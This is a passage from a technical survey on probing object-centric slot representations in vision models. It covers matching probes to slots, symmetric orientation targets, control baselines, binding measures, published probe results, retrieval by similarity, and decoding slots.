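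Loss matching can also reward slots that hold no relevant information at all. Suppose each image contains two objects whose horizontal positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The two slots differ from each other, perhaps through leftover noise from their random start, but carry nothing about position. A predictor can output 1/3 for one kind of slot and 2/3 for the other. The algorithm then pairs the lower output with whichever object is further left. The left-hand object's position averages 1/3 and the right-hand object's 2/3, each with a variance of 1/18, while a single position has a variance of 1/12. The score is therefore

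$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/18}{1/12} = \frac13$$

With $n$ objects and $n$ distinguishable slots, the same trick yields $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 0.71 for six objects. It also works for categories. If each of two objects is red or blue with equal probability, always predicting "red" from one slot and "blue" from the other is right 75% of the time after matching, compared with 50% for guessing without matching.

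Dittadi and colleagues point out this effect for models that encode the whole scene in one vector, where constant outputs may be enough to produce acceptable matches if they differ from one another. In a slot model, the shared predictor can exploit the effect only if the slots differ in some way it can use. Matching on all properties together also weakens the effect, because a pairing that suits the horizontal positions will rarely suit the vertical positions and colours as well. Dittadi and colleagues found broadly similar relationships between probe scores and segmentation quality with both kinds of matching. The effect is therefore worth checking for, but it is not a known fault in published scores.

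Mask matching can also make a model look better than it is, because it leaves out the objects the model failed to find. *When Slots Compete* (2026) discards pairs whose overlap is below 0.1 in one of its tasks, and reports the share of objects matched alongside the accuracy. For another task, it uses loss matching. *EditCLEVR* (2026), a benchmark built on pairs of scenes that differ by an edit, requires an overlap of at least 0.5 in both scenes for its semantic scores, and warns that these scores are conditional on the matched objects. For example, if a model finds 60 of 100 objects and a probe predicts the colour of 54 correctly, the accuracy is 90% for matched objects and 54% for all objects.

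Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, filter the slots more strictly. They keep only slots whose attention map has exactly one outline, reject those whose outline encloses too much of the image, and match the rest by the position of the outline's centre. This gave them 20,000 labelled slots for training and testing, but only from the cases where Slot Attention had worked cleanly.

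Racah and Chandar avoid matching by joining all the slots into one long vector and training a linear predictor for each coordinate of each object. This works because their model keeps its slots in a fixed order and an Atari game always has the same objects, such as a ball and a paddle. The score shows whether the slots together encode the ball's position, but not which slot does. The method would be a poor choice for Slot Attention, since the order of the slots changes from run to run.

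Because the method has so many options, two papers can both report "property prediction" and measure different things. *QASA* (2026) notes that the field has no unified protocol for the task, and reruns four earlier models under its own protocol, which uses loss matching on COCO.

### Scoring orientation

Squared error is unsuitable for raw angles because it ignores that they wrap around at 360 degrees. If a heart's true orientation is 1 degree and the predictor outputs 359, the prediction is only 2 degrees off, but the squared error is $358^2 = 128{,}164$ instead of 4. This also affects training. If slots for nearly identical images are labeled 1 and 359 equally often, the predictor minimizes its expected squared error by outputting 180, which is upside down.

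The usual fix is to predict the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, as *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Dynamic Object Detection in Grid Maps* (2017) does for the heading of moving objects. For two angles that differ by $\Delta$, the squared distance between the pairs is $2 - 2\cos\Delta$, which is 0.0012 for a difference of 2 degrees and reaches its maximum of 4 for opposite directions. An arctangent that uses the sign of each output converts the pair back into an angle. The signs are needed because the ratio of sine to cosine is the same at 30 and 210 degrees.

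For a square this is not enough. The same picture fits the labels 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees. Their cosine and sine pairs point in four directions a quarter turn apart, so they average to $(0,0)$. That average is the best a predictor can output, and it scores an $R^2$ of zero, even lower than the 6% that the previous section calculated for the raw angle. Now multiply the labels by four:

$$40^\circ,\quad 400^\circ,\quad 760^\circ,\quad 1120^\circ$$

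Successive values of $4\theta$ differ by a full turn, so all four have the same sine and cosine. A slot that records everything visible about the square can therefore score 1 when the target is $(\cos 4\theta, \sin 4\theta)$, the previous section's $(\cos n\theta, \sin n\theta)$ with $n = 4$.

Restricting the square's labels to the range from 0 to 90 degrees gives squares at 1 and 89 degrees labels 88 degrees apart, even though they look almost the same. Kriegler, Beleznai and Gelautz (2026) raise this objection to restricted ranges in *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation*. Multiplying the angles by four instead puts the two squares at 4 and 356 degrees, which are close together on the circle.

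Another option is to keep the full angle and measure the error to the nearest equivalent label. In *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation*, Richter-Klug and Frese (2020) compared these options on a rotating disc whose edge pattern repeats six times per turn. They trained each network 11 times and reported the run with the median loss.

| Target | Training error measured to | Angle error on test images |
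| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle restricted to one sixth of a turn | The label | 0.0099 |
| Full angle | The nearest equivalent label | 0.0378 |
| Cosine and sine of the angle | The nearest equivalent label | 0.0660 |
| Cosine and sine of six times the angle | The label | 0.0020 |

The nearest-equivalent loss performed badly, although it looks the fairest. Richter-Klug and Frese think different equivalents attract the network's output early in training, and that the output later cannot move from one to another without passing through a region of high loss. Their networks took images rather than slots as input, but their main argument applies to any predictor whose output varies continuously with its input.

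A dataset with several shapes needs several targets. In Multi-dSprites the multiplier is 1 for hearts, 2 for ellipses and 4 for squares, so one can train a probe for each shape or have a single probe output all three pairs and score only the one for the object's shape. A disc has no visible orientation, so its label should be left out. Rectangles that are nearly square repeat exactly every 180 degrees and almost repeat every 90. For these, *Rethinking Boundary Discontinuity Problem for Oriented Object Detection* (2023) predicts both $2\theta$ and $4\theta$, taking the precise angle from $4\theta$ and using $2\theta$ to choose between the two remaining candidates.

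Symmetry is a common problem. Kriegler and colleagues count 27 symmetric objects among the 30 in T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts. In three dimensions, each axis of rotation can have its own multiplier.

Rotation errors in degrees also can't be compared directly across shapes. Random guessing gives an average error of 22.5 degrees for a square, whose largest possible error is 45 degrees, but 90 degrees for a heart. An average error of 20 degrees is therefore good for a heart but barely better than guessing for a square.

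### Controls

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a constant predictor, which ignores the slot and always outputs the mean of each numerical property and the most common value of each categorical one. It shows how much of the score could come from the distribution of the labels alone. For example, an accuracy of 60% is high for CLEVR's eight colours but low for its two materials. One can also report error reduction, the share of the constant predictor's errors that the probe removes. If the constant predictor is right 75% of the time and the probe 90%, the error reduction is 60%.

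A constant predictor, however, can't benefit from loss matching in the way described above, because it gives every slot the same output. To detect a score inflated by matching, the researcher can reassign the true labels to objects at random and retrain the probe, keeping the rest of the procedure unchanged. The slots contain no information about the shuffled labels, so a score above the constant predictor's on new scenes must come from the procedure, for example from the matching or from test images that duplicate training images. In the two-object example, shuffled positions could still give an $R^2$ of 1/3.

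A predictor may also succeed because the network's architecture alone makes the property readable, and comparison with an untrained encoder tests for this. Even with random weights, an encoder's output depends on the image, and Slot Attention receives a position code before any learning. Racah and Chandar ran this control on 20 Atari games. Linear predictors of object coordinates reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.39 on an untrained network, 0.45 on each of two slot models trained without labels, and 0.84 on a network trained with the true positions. The untrained network already reached most of the slot models' score, so without the control, 0.45 would overstate what unsupervised learning achieved. On one game, Boxing, the untrained network beat both trained slot models. For models built on a pretrained network such as DINO, it makes sense to run the control twice, once with only the slot module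 untrained and once with everything untrained, to separate what the slots add from what the pretrained features already contained.

A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the slot encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For comparison, they built a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

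A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about how the vectors are organised. Dropout, a common regularisation method, did not reliably raise the selectivity, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it from 4.5 to 16.6. The slot probes of Dittadi and colleagues have 256 hidden units per layer, and those in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning* have 786. Hewitt and Liang consider sizes in the hundreds excessive for their tasks, though the right size for slots may differ.

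To adapt the idea to CLEVR, one could give each of the 96 combinations of colour, shape, material and size a random label from one to eight. Because each combination keeps its label, a probe can apply memorised labels to new scenes, which a plain shuffle doesn't allow. If a probe predicts the random labels almost as well as the eight colours, it must be recognising the combinations, including their colours, so the slots must contain colour. But the result would undermine the claim that colour is especially accessible in the slots.

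Comparing linear with deeper probes also helps test this claim. A linear probe does little computation, whereas a deeper one can also read properties stored in a nonlinear form, like the colour in the first section's example, which was stored in the signs of two coordinates. Dittadi and colleagues used linear probes and networks with one to three hidden layers. They often found little difference, although a single hidden layer clearly improved colour prediction for Slot Attention on CLEVR. If even the deepest probe fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may have had too few examples.

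None of these controls detects a probe that infers one property from another. Suppose 95% of the cubes in a dataset are red and 95% of the balls are blue. A probe that reads only shape will get the colour right 95% of the time, easily beat the constant predictor, and may well be linear. Testing on only blue cubes and red balls exposes the problem, because a probe that relies on shape will score 0%, while one that reads colour will do as well as before. For photographs, the same test can use objects with unusual colours, such as green bananas.

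A drop on such scenes doesn't prove that the colour is missing, since the probe may have relied on shape because it was easier to read. Retraining the probe on scenes where shape and colour are independent would show whether the slot encodes colour. If the object-centric model was never trained on a blue cube, its encoder might also fail on one. Greff and colleagues tested for this by removing all green spheres from the training images, and their model could still reconstruct a green sphere.

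### Measuring which colour goes with which shape

Separate scores for colour and shape can hide a serious error, in which slots mix the properties of different objects. Suppose a scene contains a red cube and a blue ball, but one slot encodes "red ball" and the other "blue cube". If a researcher uses loss matching separately for each property, the colours and shapes both match perfectly. Matching on both properties together reveals the error, because any assignment of slots to objects gets half the properties wrong.

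Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a direct measure of binding, which means representing which features belong to the same object. They describe a scene by two lists. The feature code $F$ records which colours and shapes are present anywhere, and the object code $O$ records which combinations are present. For a representation $Z$, they define binding information as $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits that $Z$ provides about the object code. A representation that merely lists features also provides some of these bits, so they subtract its information about features:

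$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The equation holds because the object code determines the feature code. Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain either a red cube and a blue ball, or a blue cube and a red ball. Both scenes have the same feature code, so a representation that lists only features provides zero bits about which scene is present. One that also binds the features correctly provides the one bit needed to tell the two scenes apart.

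To estimate the measure, Huang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in each code, $H(O)$ and $H(F)$, from the way they generated the images. They then train probes to predict whether each possible object is present, given $Z$ and the answers for the objects earlier in the list. The summed cross-entropy $L_O$ estimates the uncertainty that remains about $O$ once $Z$ is known. Probes for the features give $L_F$ in the same way, and the estimate is

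$$H(O) - L_O - \bigl(H(F) - L_F\bigr)$$

An imperfect probe's loss is too high. This lowers the estimate of binding when the error is in an object probe but raises it when the error is in a feature probe, so a weak feature probe can make binding look better than it is.

The main test used images with 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The representation came from DINOv2, a vision transformer that produces one vector for each image patch and one summary vector for the whole image. From the summary vector, linear probes recovered only 0.8% of the binding information beyond features, and deep networks recovered 42.4%. Probes that could attend to the separate patch vectors recovered 94.1%. The linear probes' failure is unsurprising, because a weighted sum can add evidence for "red" to evidence for "cube" but cannot determine whether both belong to the same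 object.

Huang and colleagues tested only vision transformers, not slot models. If one slot holds "red, on the left" and another "cube, on the left", a flexible probe with access to all the slots could use the shared location to match "red" with "cube". The measure would then indicate good binding even though the object is split across two slots. The high score for patch vectors also shows that a set of vectors can carry binding information without having one vector per object. A fairer test for slots would give the probe only one slot at a time. The measure also needs a fixed list of discrete features, so position and orientation would have to be divided into bins.

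## What predictors trained on slots have found

Dittadi and colleagues ran what is probably still the largest controlled study of slots with probes. They trained four object-centric models on five datasets, with ten random starts for each combination. For comparison, they trained two versions of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes the whole scene in one vector, with five random starts for each version on each dataset, bringing the total to 250 models. No earlier paper had tested any of the four object-centric models on all five datasets, so they reimplemented these models and adjusted the settings as best they could.

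Slot Attention finds objects by making slots compete for image features. MONet and GENESIS split off one region of the image after another and encode each region separately. SPACE uses a grid of cells to put bounding boxes around objects. The probes received everything a model stores about an object, including any variables reserved for location, so a good position score for SPACE partly reflects its design.

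The five datasets were CLEVR, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes (three Tetris pieces on a black background), Shapestacks (towers of coloured blocks) and Objects Room. Objects Room has no property labels, so the probes cover only the other four.

Probes with one hidden layer predicted the properties accurately in most cases, though the results varied between models and datasets. Dittadi and colleagues plot the scores as bars and discuss them mostly in words. The clearest single result is for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes, where even a linear probe identified the shape perfectly. In many other cases, too, a larger probe made almost no difference. These are their examples of cases where it clearly helped:

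| Property | Dataset | Models | What improved the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | CLEVR | Slot Attention | One hidden layer |
| Shape | CLEVR | MONet, Slot Attention | One hidden layer |
| Colour | Tetrominoes | MONet, GENESIS, SPACE | One hidden layer |
| Position | Multi-dSprites | SPACE | One hidden layer |
| Shape | Multi-dSprites | SPACE | More than one hidden layer |
| Shape | Tetrominoes | MONet, GENESIS, SPACE | More than one hidden layer |

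All but one of these cases concern colour or shape. The slots held more information about these properties than a weighted sum of their coordinates could extract. The model also affects how easily a property can be extracted. Predicting the shapes in Tetrominoes took no hidden layer with Slot Attention's slots, but several with those of the other three models.

### Slots compared with a single vector

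The VAE vectors had 64 numbers for each slot an object-centric model would use on the same dataset. The VAE probe had to predict the properties of all the objects at once from the whole vector. It usually scored lower than the slot probes, but not always by much. For colour and size on CLEVR, and for colour on Tetrominoes, it did far better than a constant predictor.

Some of the VAEs' other good scores mean less than they seem to, because varied constant answers can also score well under matching. Such constants scored well for horizontal and vertical position on three datasets, for scale on Multi-dSprites and for colour on Shapestacks.

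For two properties, shape on Tetrominoes and colour on Shapestacks, the VAEs' scores were no better than the constant predictor's with a linear probe, but fairly high with one or two hidden layers. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the VAE vectors contain the information in a less accessible form. That seems right, but the VAE's probe also has a harder task. A slot probe describes one object, while the VAE's probe must also determine which object each of its outputs describes. Some of the gap between VAEs and slots may come from that extra step rather than from how the vector stores colour or shape.

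### Better masks, better probe scores

Dittadi and colleagues also ranked their object-centric models by ARI and by probe score, and the two rankings agreed strongly for every property on every labelled dataset. Reconstruction error also predicted probe scores, but generally less well. Slot Attention often spread the background over many slots, which lowered its score on segmentation measures that penalise this, but seems to have had little effect on its probe scores.

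Each ranking mixes differences between the four designs with differences between runs of the same design, so it doesn't show that picking the run with the best masks would help someone who has already decided to use Slot Attention.

The difference between ARI and reconstruction error as predictors of probe scores is clearer with textured objects. In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) used an image-stylising network to retexture the objects in CLEVR and Multi-dSprites, then trained MONet and Slot Attention on the results. With its standard settings, MONet reconstructed the images much better than Slot Attention did, but it grouped pixels by colour, so one slot held same-coloured fragments of several objects. Slot Attention blurred the textures but kept the objects more intact. Slot Attention's slots gave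 better property predictions throughout, even after Papa and colleagues tuned both models. ARI again correlated closely with the probe scores, while reconstruction error correlated only weakly.

They point out that the labelled properties have little to do with texture, so a model can lose the texture and still score well. The result also shows a limit of the argument from reconstruction. MONet's slots together held enough information to reconstruct the scene, but no slot corresponded to one object, and a probe that reads one slot at a time needs that correspondence.

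Video models show a similar pattern. *Slot State Space Models* (2024) compares its model with SAVi, an extension of Slot Attention to video, on the two simplest MOVi datasets. The new model produced tighter masks and split fewer objects. Probes also predicted object properties, such as shape and position, more accurately from its slots.

These findings are consistent with the complaint by Singh and colleagues that object discovery is a poor proxy for usefulness. Good masks don't guarantee good probe scores, even though such scores are unlikely when the masks are bad.

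### Position

There is more evidence that slots encode position than any other property, and models are also given the most help with position. When Locatello and colleagues removed Slot Attention's position code in a supervised task on CLEVR scenes, its predictions of position became clearly less accurate but its predictions of categories did not. The score counts a predicted object as correct only if all its categories are right and its position is within a set distance of the true one.

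The experiment shows that the network relies on the code to locate objects precisely, even when training on labels rewards precision. It doesn't measure how much position information an unsupervised slot would hold without the code. For the unsupervised model, Locatello and colleagues report only that ARI also fell significantly, so removing the code worsens the separation of objects as well as the prediction of their coordinates.

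Position also seems to need more rounds of attention than the categories do. In one four-object scene, which Locatello and colleagues picked because it was difficult, the supervised network had every category right after the first round. Its positions were off by 0.48 to 0.87 units, in a scene about six units wide. After three rounds, the errors were 0.07 to 0.47 units.

The Atari probes of Racah and Chandar tested position without labels in the slot model's training, and without reconstruction either. Their Slot Contrastive Network learns to pick out a slot's successor in the next frame from among slots taken at other times, and to tell its slots apart. They compared it with CSWM, which predicts how the slots will change. As the previous section reported, both models averaged an $R^2$ of 0.45 over 20 games, against 0.39 for an untrained network. The averages hide large differences between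 games:

| Game | Untrained network | Slot Contrastive Network | CSWM | Network trained on positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Pong | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Private Eye | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Video Pinball | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each of the two slot models beat the untrained network on only 11 of the 20 games. Racah and Chandar observe that CSWM does well in games where a few objects often interact, such as Pong, and in games with predictable motion, such as Freeway. They think it does well with predictable motion because its training rewards accurate prediction. In Video Pinball the motion is less regular, and training removed nearly all the position information that a linear probe could read from the untrained network.

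Their probe read all the slots together, so they also used its weights to measure how many slots contribute to each object's coordinates. The measure is 1 if only one slot contributes and 0 if all slots contribute equally. CSWM scored 0.304 and the network trained on positions 0.266, but the Slot Contrastive Network scored 0.014, hardly more than the untrained network's 0.007. Its information about each object's coordinates was spread almost evenly over the slots, which is severe fragmentation. A good $R^2$ for the ball in Pong therefore doesn't mean that this model has a slot for the ball.

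The appendix of *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports probes for DINOSAUR on photographs. The probes predict an object's category and the coordinates of its centre. They follow the design of Dittadi and colleagues, with 10,000 training images from COCO and 5,000 test images. Because the models had seven slots, the test included only the six largest objects in each image.

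DINOSAUR predicted the horizontal coordinate about as well as Slot Attention trained on pixels, and the vertical coordinate better. The pixel-trained model could get a fair position score without its slots capturing objects. On COCO, its masks follow patterns that have little to do with objects, but a slot that covers a fixed part of the image still indicates a rough location, and loss matching can pair it with whichever object lies nearby. DINOSAUR's version with a Transformer decoder did slightly worse on coordinates than the version that decodes each slot separately, perhaps because the Transformer version's slots often covered several separate objects, and the centre of such a group may lie on none of them.

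### Newer models, and a problem with units

The most recent detailed scores are for models that decode slots by diffusion. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* reports probes for its model, CODA, on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, using mask matching. It takes the scores of the older models from earlier papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, whose model is called LSD. SLATE, the oldest model in the comparison, has a Transformer decoder. The scores for MOVi-E are:

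| Model | Decoder pretrained on captioned images | Position (squared error) | 3D box (squared error) | Category (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLATE | No | 2.09 | 3.36 | 38.9% |
| LSD | No | 1.85 | 2.94 | 43.0% |
| SlotAdapt | Yes | 1.77 | 3.75 | 43.9% |
| CODA | Yes | 0.01 | 4.22 | 78.1% |

CODA's reported position error is more than 100 times lower than that of the older models, probably because the units differ. If CODA's positions run from 0 to 1, always guessing the middle would give a squared error of at most 0.25 per coordinate, so errors near 2 must be on another scale. CODA also has the worst error for 3D boxes, which would be strange if it located objects a hundred times more precisely than the others. The error on MOVi-C drops similarly, from 1.14 for the best older model to 0.01 for CODA. Reporting $R^2$ would have avoided this problem, because it doesn't depend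 on the units.

### Category and shape

The rise in category accuracy from 44% to 78% is easier to believe because accuracy has no units. On MOVi-C, CODA reached 74%, compared with 46% for LSD. DINOSAUR predicted COCO's 80 categories with 25% higher accuracy than the pixel-trained Slot Attention. Adding a hidden layer to DINOSAUR's probe helped slightly, and adding more layers didn't help further.

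CODA and DINOSAUR both build their slots from pretrained features that already group images by content. Neither set of scores comes with a control that probes each object's pretrained features directly. The scores therefore show that the slots contain category information, but this information may come from the pretrained features rather than from slot learning.

Evidence that slots encode geometric shape comes mainly from images of rendered solids and flat figures. It is strong for Slot Attention, although on CLEVR the probe needed a hidden layer to predict shape well. A category such as "mug" combines shape with texture and typical colour, so predicting categories well on MOVi or COCO does not show that slots encode shape itself.

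### Size, colour and material

CLEVR has only two object sizes, and Multi-dSprites has six scales. Any model that reconstructs the image can encode size fairly easily, because a change in size alters many pixels. On CLEVR, predictors could recover size even from the VAE vectors. For scanned objects, the closest test is predicting the 3D box, where the error combines size and position. The newest model did worst on that test.

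There is good evidence that slots encode colour on simple scenes. Dittadi and colleagues predicted it as one of six or eight categories on three datasets, and as three numbers on Multi-dSprites. But Slot Attention needed a predictor with a hidden layer on CLEVR, which suggests that its slots don't store colour in a purely linear form. Colour hasn't been tested in the probes for photographs, since *QASA*'s shared COCO protocol, like DINOSAUR's, covers only category and centre.

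*Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) looks for properties including colour, position and shape in its object vectors. It trains boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and reports a higher average $R^2$ than for the comparison models. It interprets this as evidence that the vectors are disentangled. But boosted trees can combine many coordinates, so their success shows only that the vectors contain the information.

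Evidence on material is thinner. CLEVR labels material only as rubber or metal, so predicting it correctly there is weak evidence of how well slots encode the range of surfaces found in photographs. Dittadi and colleagues include material among the properties they predict but don't single it out as easy or hard.

### Orientation

Very few studies probe slots for orientation. Dittadi and colleagues, Racah and Chandar, and the papers on DINOSAUR and CODA all test position, but none reports a probe for an object's angle. Part of the reason may be that, as Singh and colleagues object, every new property requires training another probe, and a probe needs labels that many datasets lack. Orientation is also an ambiguous target, which makes it harder to probe.

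The labels for Tetrominoes provide one good piece of indirect evidence that slots encode orientation. The dataset's 19 "shapes" are the seven Tetris pieces in each of their distinguishable quarter turns. A T-piece pointing up and a T-piece pointing left count as different shapes, as do the horizontal and vertical bars, while the square piece has only one label. A linear probe predicted these labels perfectly from Slot Attention's slots, so the slots encoded which way each piece was turned as well as which piece it was.

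This is an easy case because the pieces never overlap and they stand on a black background. A quarter turn also moves whole blocks of pixels, so a model that didn't encode it would have a large reconstruction error. We can't infer from this result whether a slot records a turn of ten degrees, or which way a scanned shoe points.

If a 3D box in MOVi turns with its object, the positions of its corners depend on the object's orientation as well as its position and size. A single error for the whole box therefore doesn't show which of the three the slot encodes incorrectly.

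*Invariant Slot Attention* (2023) describes orientation as much more ambiguous than position and scale. Its model is designed to estimate an angle from the longest direction of each slot's attention mask, and it uses that angle to describe the surrounding pixels relative to the object. For a square, the longest direction is arbitrary. The paper evaluates the model by its masks and reconstructions and doesn't compare the angles with true ones.

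### Comparing slots without a trained predictor

The results so far depend on predictors that learned from labels which parts of a slot to use. Wagner and Harmeling (2025), in *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)*, used slots to search for similar images without such a predictor. They used SlotDiffusion to compute slots for 50 query images and 5,000 candidates from CLEVR. For each query slot, they found the most similar slot in a candidate image by cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities to score the candidate. They checked how many of the ten top-scoring images matched the query on given attributes, and repeated the test seven times with new queries.

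| Attributes that must match | Share of the top ten that match, SlotDiffusion |
| --- | --- |
| Shape | 76.3% |
| Shape and size | 56.3% |
| Shape, size and material | 39.5% |
| Shape, size, material and colour | 12.0% |

On CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with realistic textures, the share for all four attributes was 1.4%. Wagner and Harmeling conclude that slot representations poorly capture both broad attributes such as shape and finer ones such as colour.

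Some of the decline in the table is expected because fewer scenes contain a match when more attributes are specified. If a scene has six objects with independent, evenly distributed attributes, it has a 91% chance of containing a cube but only a 6% chance of containing a small red metal cube. Even random retrieval would therefore score much lower on four attributes than on one, but Wagner and Harmeling don't include it as a baseline.

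Comparing the slots with other representations on the same task is more informative. A DINO summary vector, computed after masking out the background, scored 13.0% on all four attributes, about the same as the slots. Wagner and Harmeling's method, which adds codes from a small autoencoder trained on patches of the objects, reached 56.4%. So cosine similarity can work well on this task with a suitable representation, but SlotDiffusion's slots are not suitable.

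This is compatible with accurate probes. Suppose a slot has three coordinates. The first two form an arrow of length 3 whose direction depends on where the object is, and the third is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Compare a red cube at $(3, 0, 1)$ with two others:

$$\cos\bigl((3,0,1),\,(3,0,-1)\bigr) = \frac{9-1}{10} = 0.8, \qquad \cos\bigl((3,0,1),\,(-3,0,1)\bigr) = \frac{-9+1}{10} = -0.8$$

The search ranks a blue cube in the same place as the query far above a red cube on the opposite side. A linear probe still reads the colour perfectly by giving the first two coordinates a weight of zero. The probe learns from labels which differences to ignore, while cosine similarity weighs every difference by its size. Searching with whole images makes this worse because the average gives mostly-background slots as much weight as slots that hold objects.

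Two findings suggest that real slots behave somewhat like this. On COCO, a probe could predict an object's category from DINOSAUR's slots, but the slots clustered poorly without labels. Segmentations based on clustering the slots overlapped with the true regions by 13.4% on average, compared with 24.0% for segmentations based on DINO features averaged over each slot's mask. Gandhi and colleagues found that changing one attribute in the same way moves the slots of different objects in similar directions. On CLEVR and its variants, the cosine between two such directions was 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes to different attributes. A linear probe can use a shared direction even if most of the variation between slots is in other directions. On MOVi-C the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10, so the explanation may not carry over to realistic objects.

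The gap is also wider because the two kinds of study score results differently. Probe studies usually report each property separately. If a probe gets each of four properties right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 66% of objects.

A simpler possibility is that SlotDiffusion's slots hold less information about colour and material than the slots that Dittadi and colleagues probed. One could test this for colour by training a linear probe on the slots from the retrieval test, then repeating the search using only the directions that the probe relies on. If the probe succeeded and the search improved, that would show that the slots encode colour and that cosine similarity over the whole slot had obscured it. If even a deeper probe failed, the slots probably lack colour information.

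## Decoding a slot, and editing it before decoding

Researchers can inspect a trained slot model's slots without labels by running its decoder on them. They can decode a single slot and look at the picture, or edit the slot first and see how the picture changes. The pictures are easy to take in, but researchers can easily misread them because they depend on the decoder as well as the slot.

### Decoding one slot

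A decoder that decodes each slot separately outputs a picture and a mask, and a property may show up in only one of them. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) decoded slots for scenes of flat coloured shapes. The picture was usually filled entirely with the shape's colour, and the mask gave the outline and position of the square or heart. Someone who looked only at the pictures would conclude that the slots did not encode shape or position.

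The pictures extend past the objects because MONet's training loss weights each slot's errors by its mask, so it doesn't constrain the rest of the picture. That part can still be informative. On CLEVR, the picture for a partly hidden solid showed the whole solid, and Greff and colleagues report the same for their model, IODINE. The hidden part isn't in the image, so the model must have filled it in from what it learned about such solids in training. Slots with empty masks tend to yield vague background patterns that describe no object in the scene.

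A softmax normalises the masks across slots, so a slot decoded alone has a mask of 1 everywhere and its outline disappears. Decoding it with the other slots avoids this, but then its mask also depends on them. Burgess and colleagues left out the normalisation to show one slot's outline by itself.

A detail in the decoded picture is evidence about the slot only if a different slot would have changed that detail. If nearly all the mugs in the training images are white inside, the decoder can make the inside white for any slot that encodes a mug, even when the slot contains no information about the inside. Decoding the slot of a mug that is black inside would test this. If the picture shows a black inside, that information must have come from the slot.

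If a decoded image is missing a detail, such as the pattern on a vase, the slot may lack that detail or the decoder may be unable to draw it. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* notes that the standard slot-by-slot decoder often produces blurry or overly smooth images, and gives this as the main reason for replacing it with a pretrained diffusion model.

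### Diffusion decoders

A pretrained diffusion decoder has the opposite fault, since it can draw a convincing pattern even when the slot doesn't specify one. The decoder starts from random noise, so a researcher can decode the same slot several times with different noise. If the vase is blue every time but its pattern keeps changing, the pattern did not come from the slot. The blue probably did, but a decoder that makes all vases blue would give the same result, so the test also needs slots from vases of other colours.

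Decoding a lone slot also gives such a decoder a kind of input it never received in training. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* tried this with Stable-LSD, a version of LSD with a pretrained decoder. The full set of slots reconstructed the image well, but single slots did not produce coherent objects. The paper gives two reasons: an object's information can be fragmented across slots, because training rewards only the whole set, and the decoder was never trained on single slots. Fragmentation would mean that the slot is incomplete, but if the decoder's training is the cause, the slot may be fine and a probe that reads one slot at a time could still succeed.

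CODA, the paper's own model, adds register slots, which do not depend on the image and absorb attention that fits none of the object slots. The paper reports that this makes single-slot images more faithful. To measure this, it generates an image from each of the six slots of every validation image and compares the results with real training images using FID and KID, which measure how similar two collections of images are. But a decoder that ignored its slot and drew a random realistic scene would score very well, so the scores are weak evidence that an image matches the slot's own object.

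Some of the decoded image may not come from the slots. *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Akan and Yemez, 2025), the original SlotAdapt paper, describes a decoder with a register that stores information about the overall scene. If someone decodes one slot with that register still in place, the register may supply the lighting or the background.

### Traversals

A single decoded image can suggest that a slot encodes colour, but it doesn't show how. To find out, researchers use traversals, in which they change one coordinate of the slot in steps, keep the others fixed and decode the slot after each step. If only the colour changes, the coordinate controls colour.

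Burgess and colleagues did this for MONet on images of a room with one to three objects. Each slot had 16 coordinates, and training included a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They varied one coordinate at a time from −1 to 1 and found that many controlled a recognisable feature. Some, such as those for shape, affected only slots that held objects. Object colour and background colour had separate coordinates, and one coordinate switched a slot between kinds of content. So the effect of a coordinate can depend on what else is in the slot. They picked the coordinates and named their effects by eye, and they say the disentanglement needs a fuller assessment.

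Greff and colleagues compared IODINE with a VAE. When trained on images of single objects, the VAE learned coordinates with separate, recognisable effects. When trained on scenes with several objects, it learned coordinates that changed several properties of several objects together. IODINE was also trained on scenes with several objects, but changing one coordinate of one slot altered one property of one object, an orange cylinder in their example. They conclude that a common format for all objects helps to separate properties as well as objects. The evidence is again a set of selected pictures with the researchers' own labels.

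*SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021) describes a video model that stores each object's lasting features in one set of vectors and whatever changes from frame to frame for the whole scene, such as the viewpoint, in another. On videos of a simulated playroom, adding fixed offsets to single coordinates changed an object's colour, size, position or identity. But changing the position of some shelves only slid them along the wall, and a rubber duck did not turn into a chest of drawers, because chests of drawers always stand against a wall in the training data.

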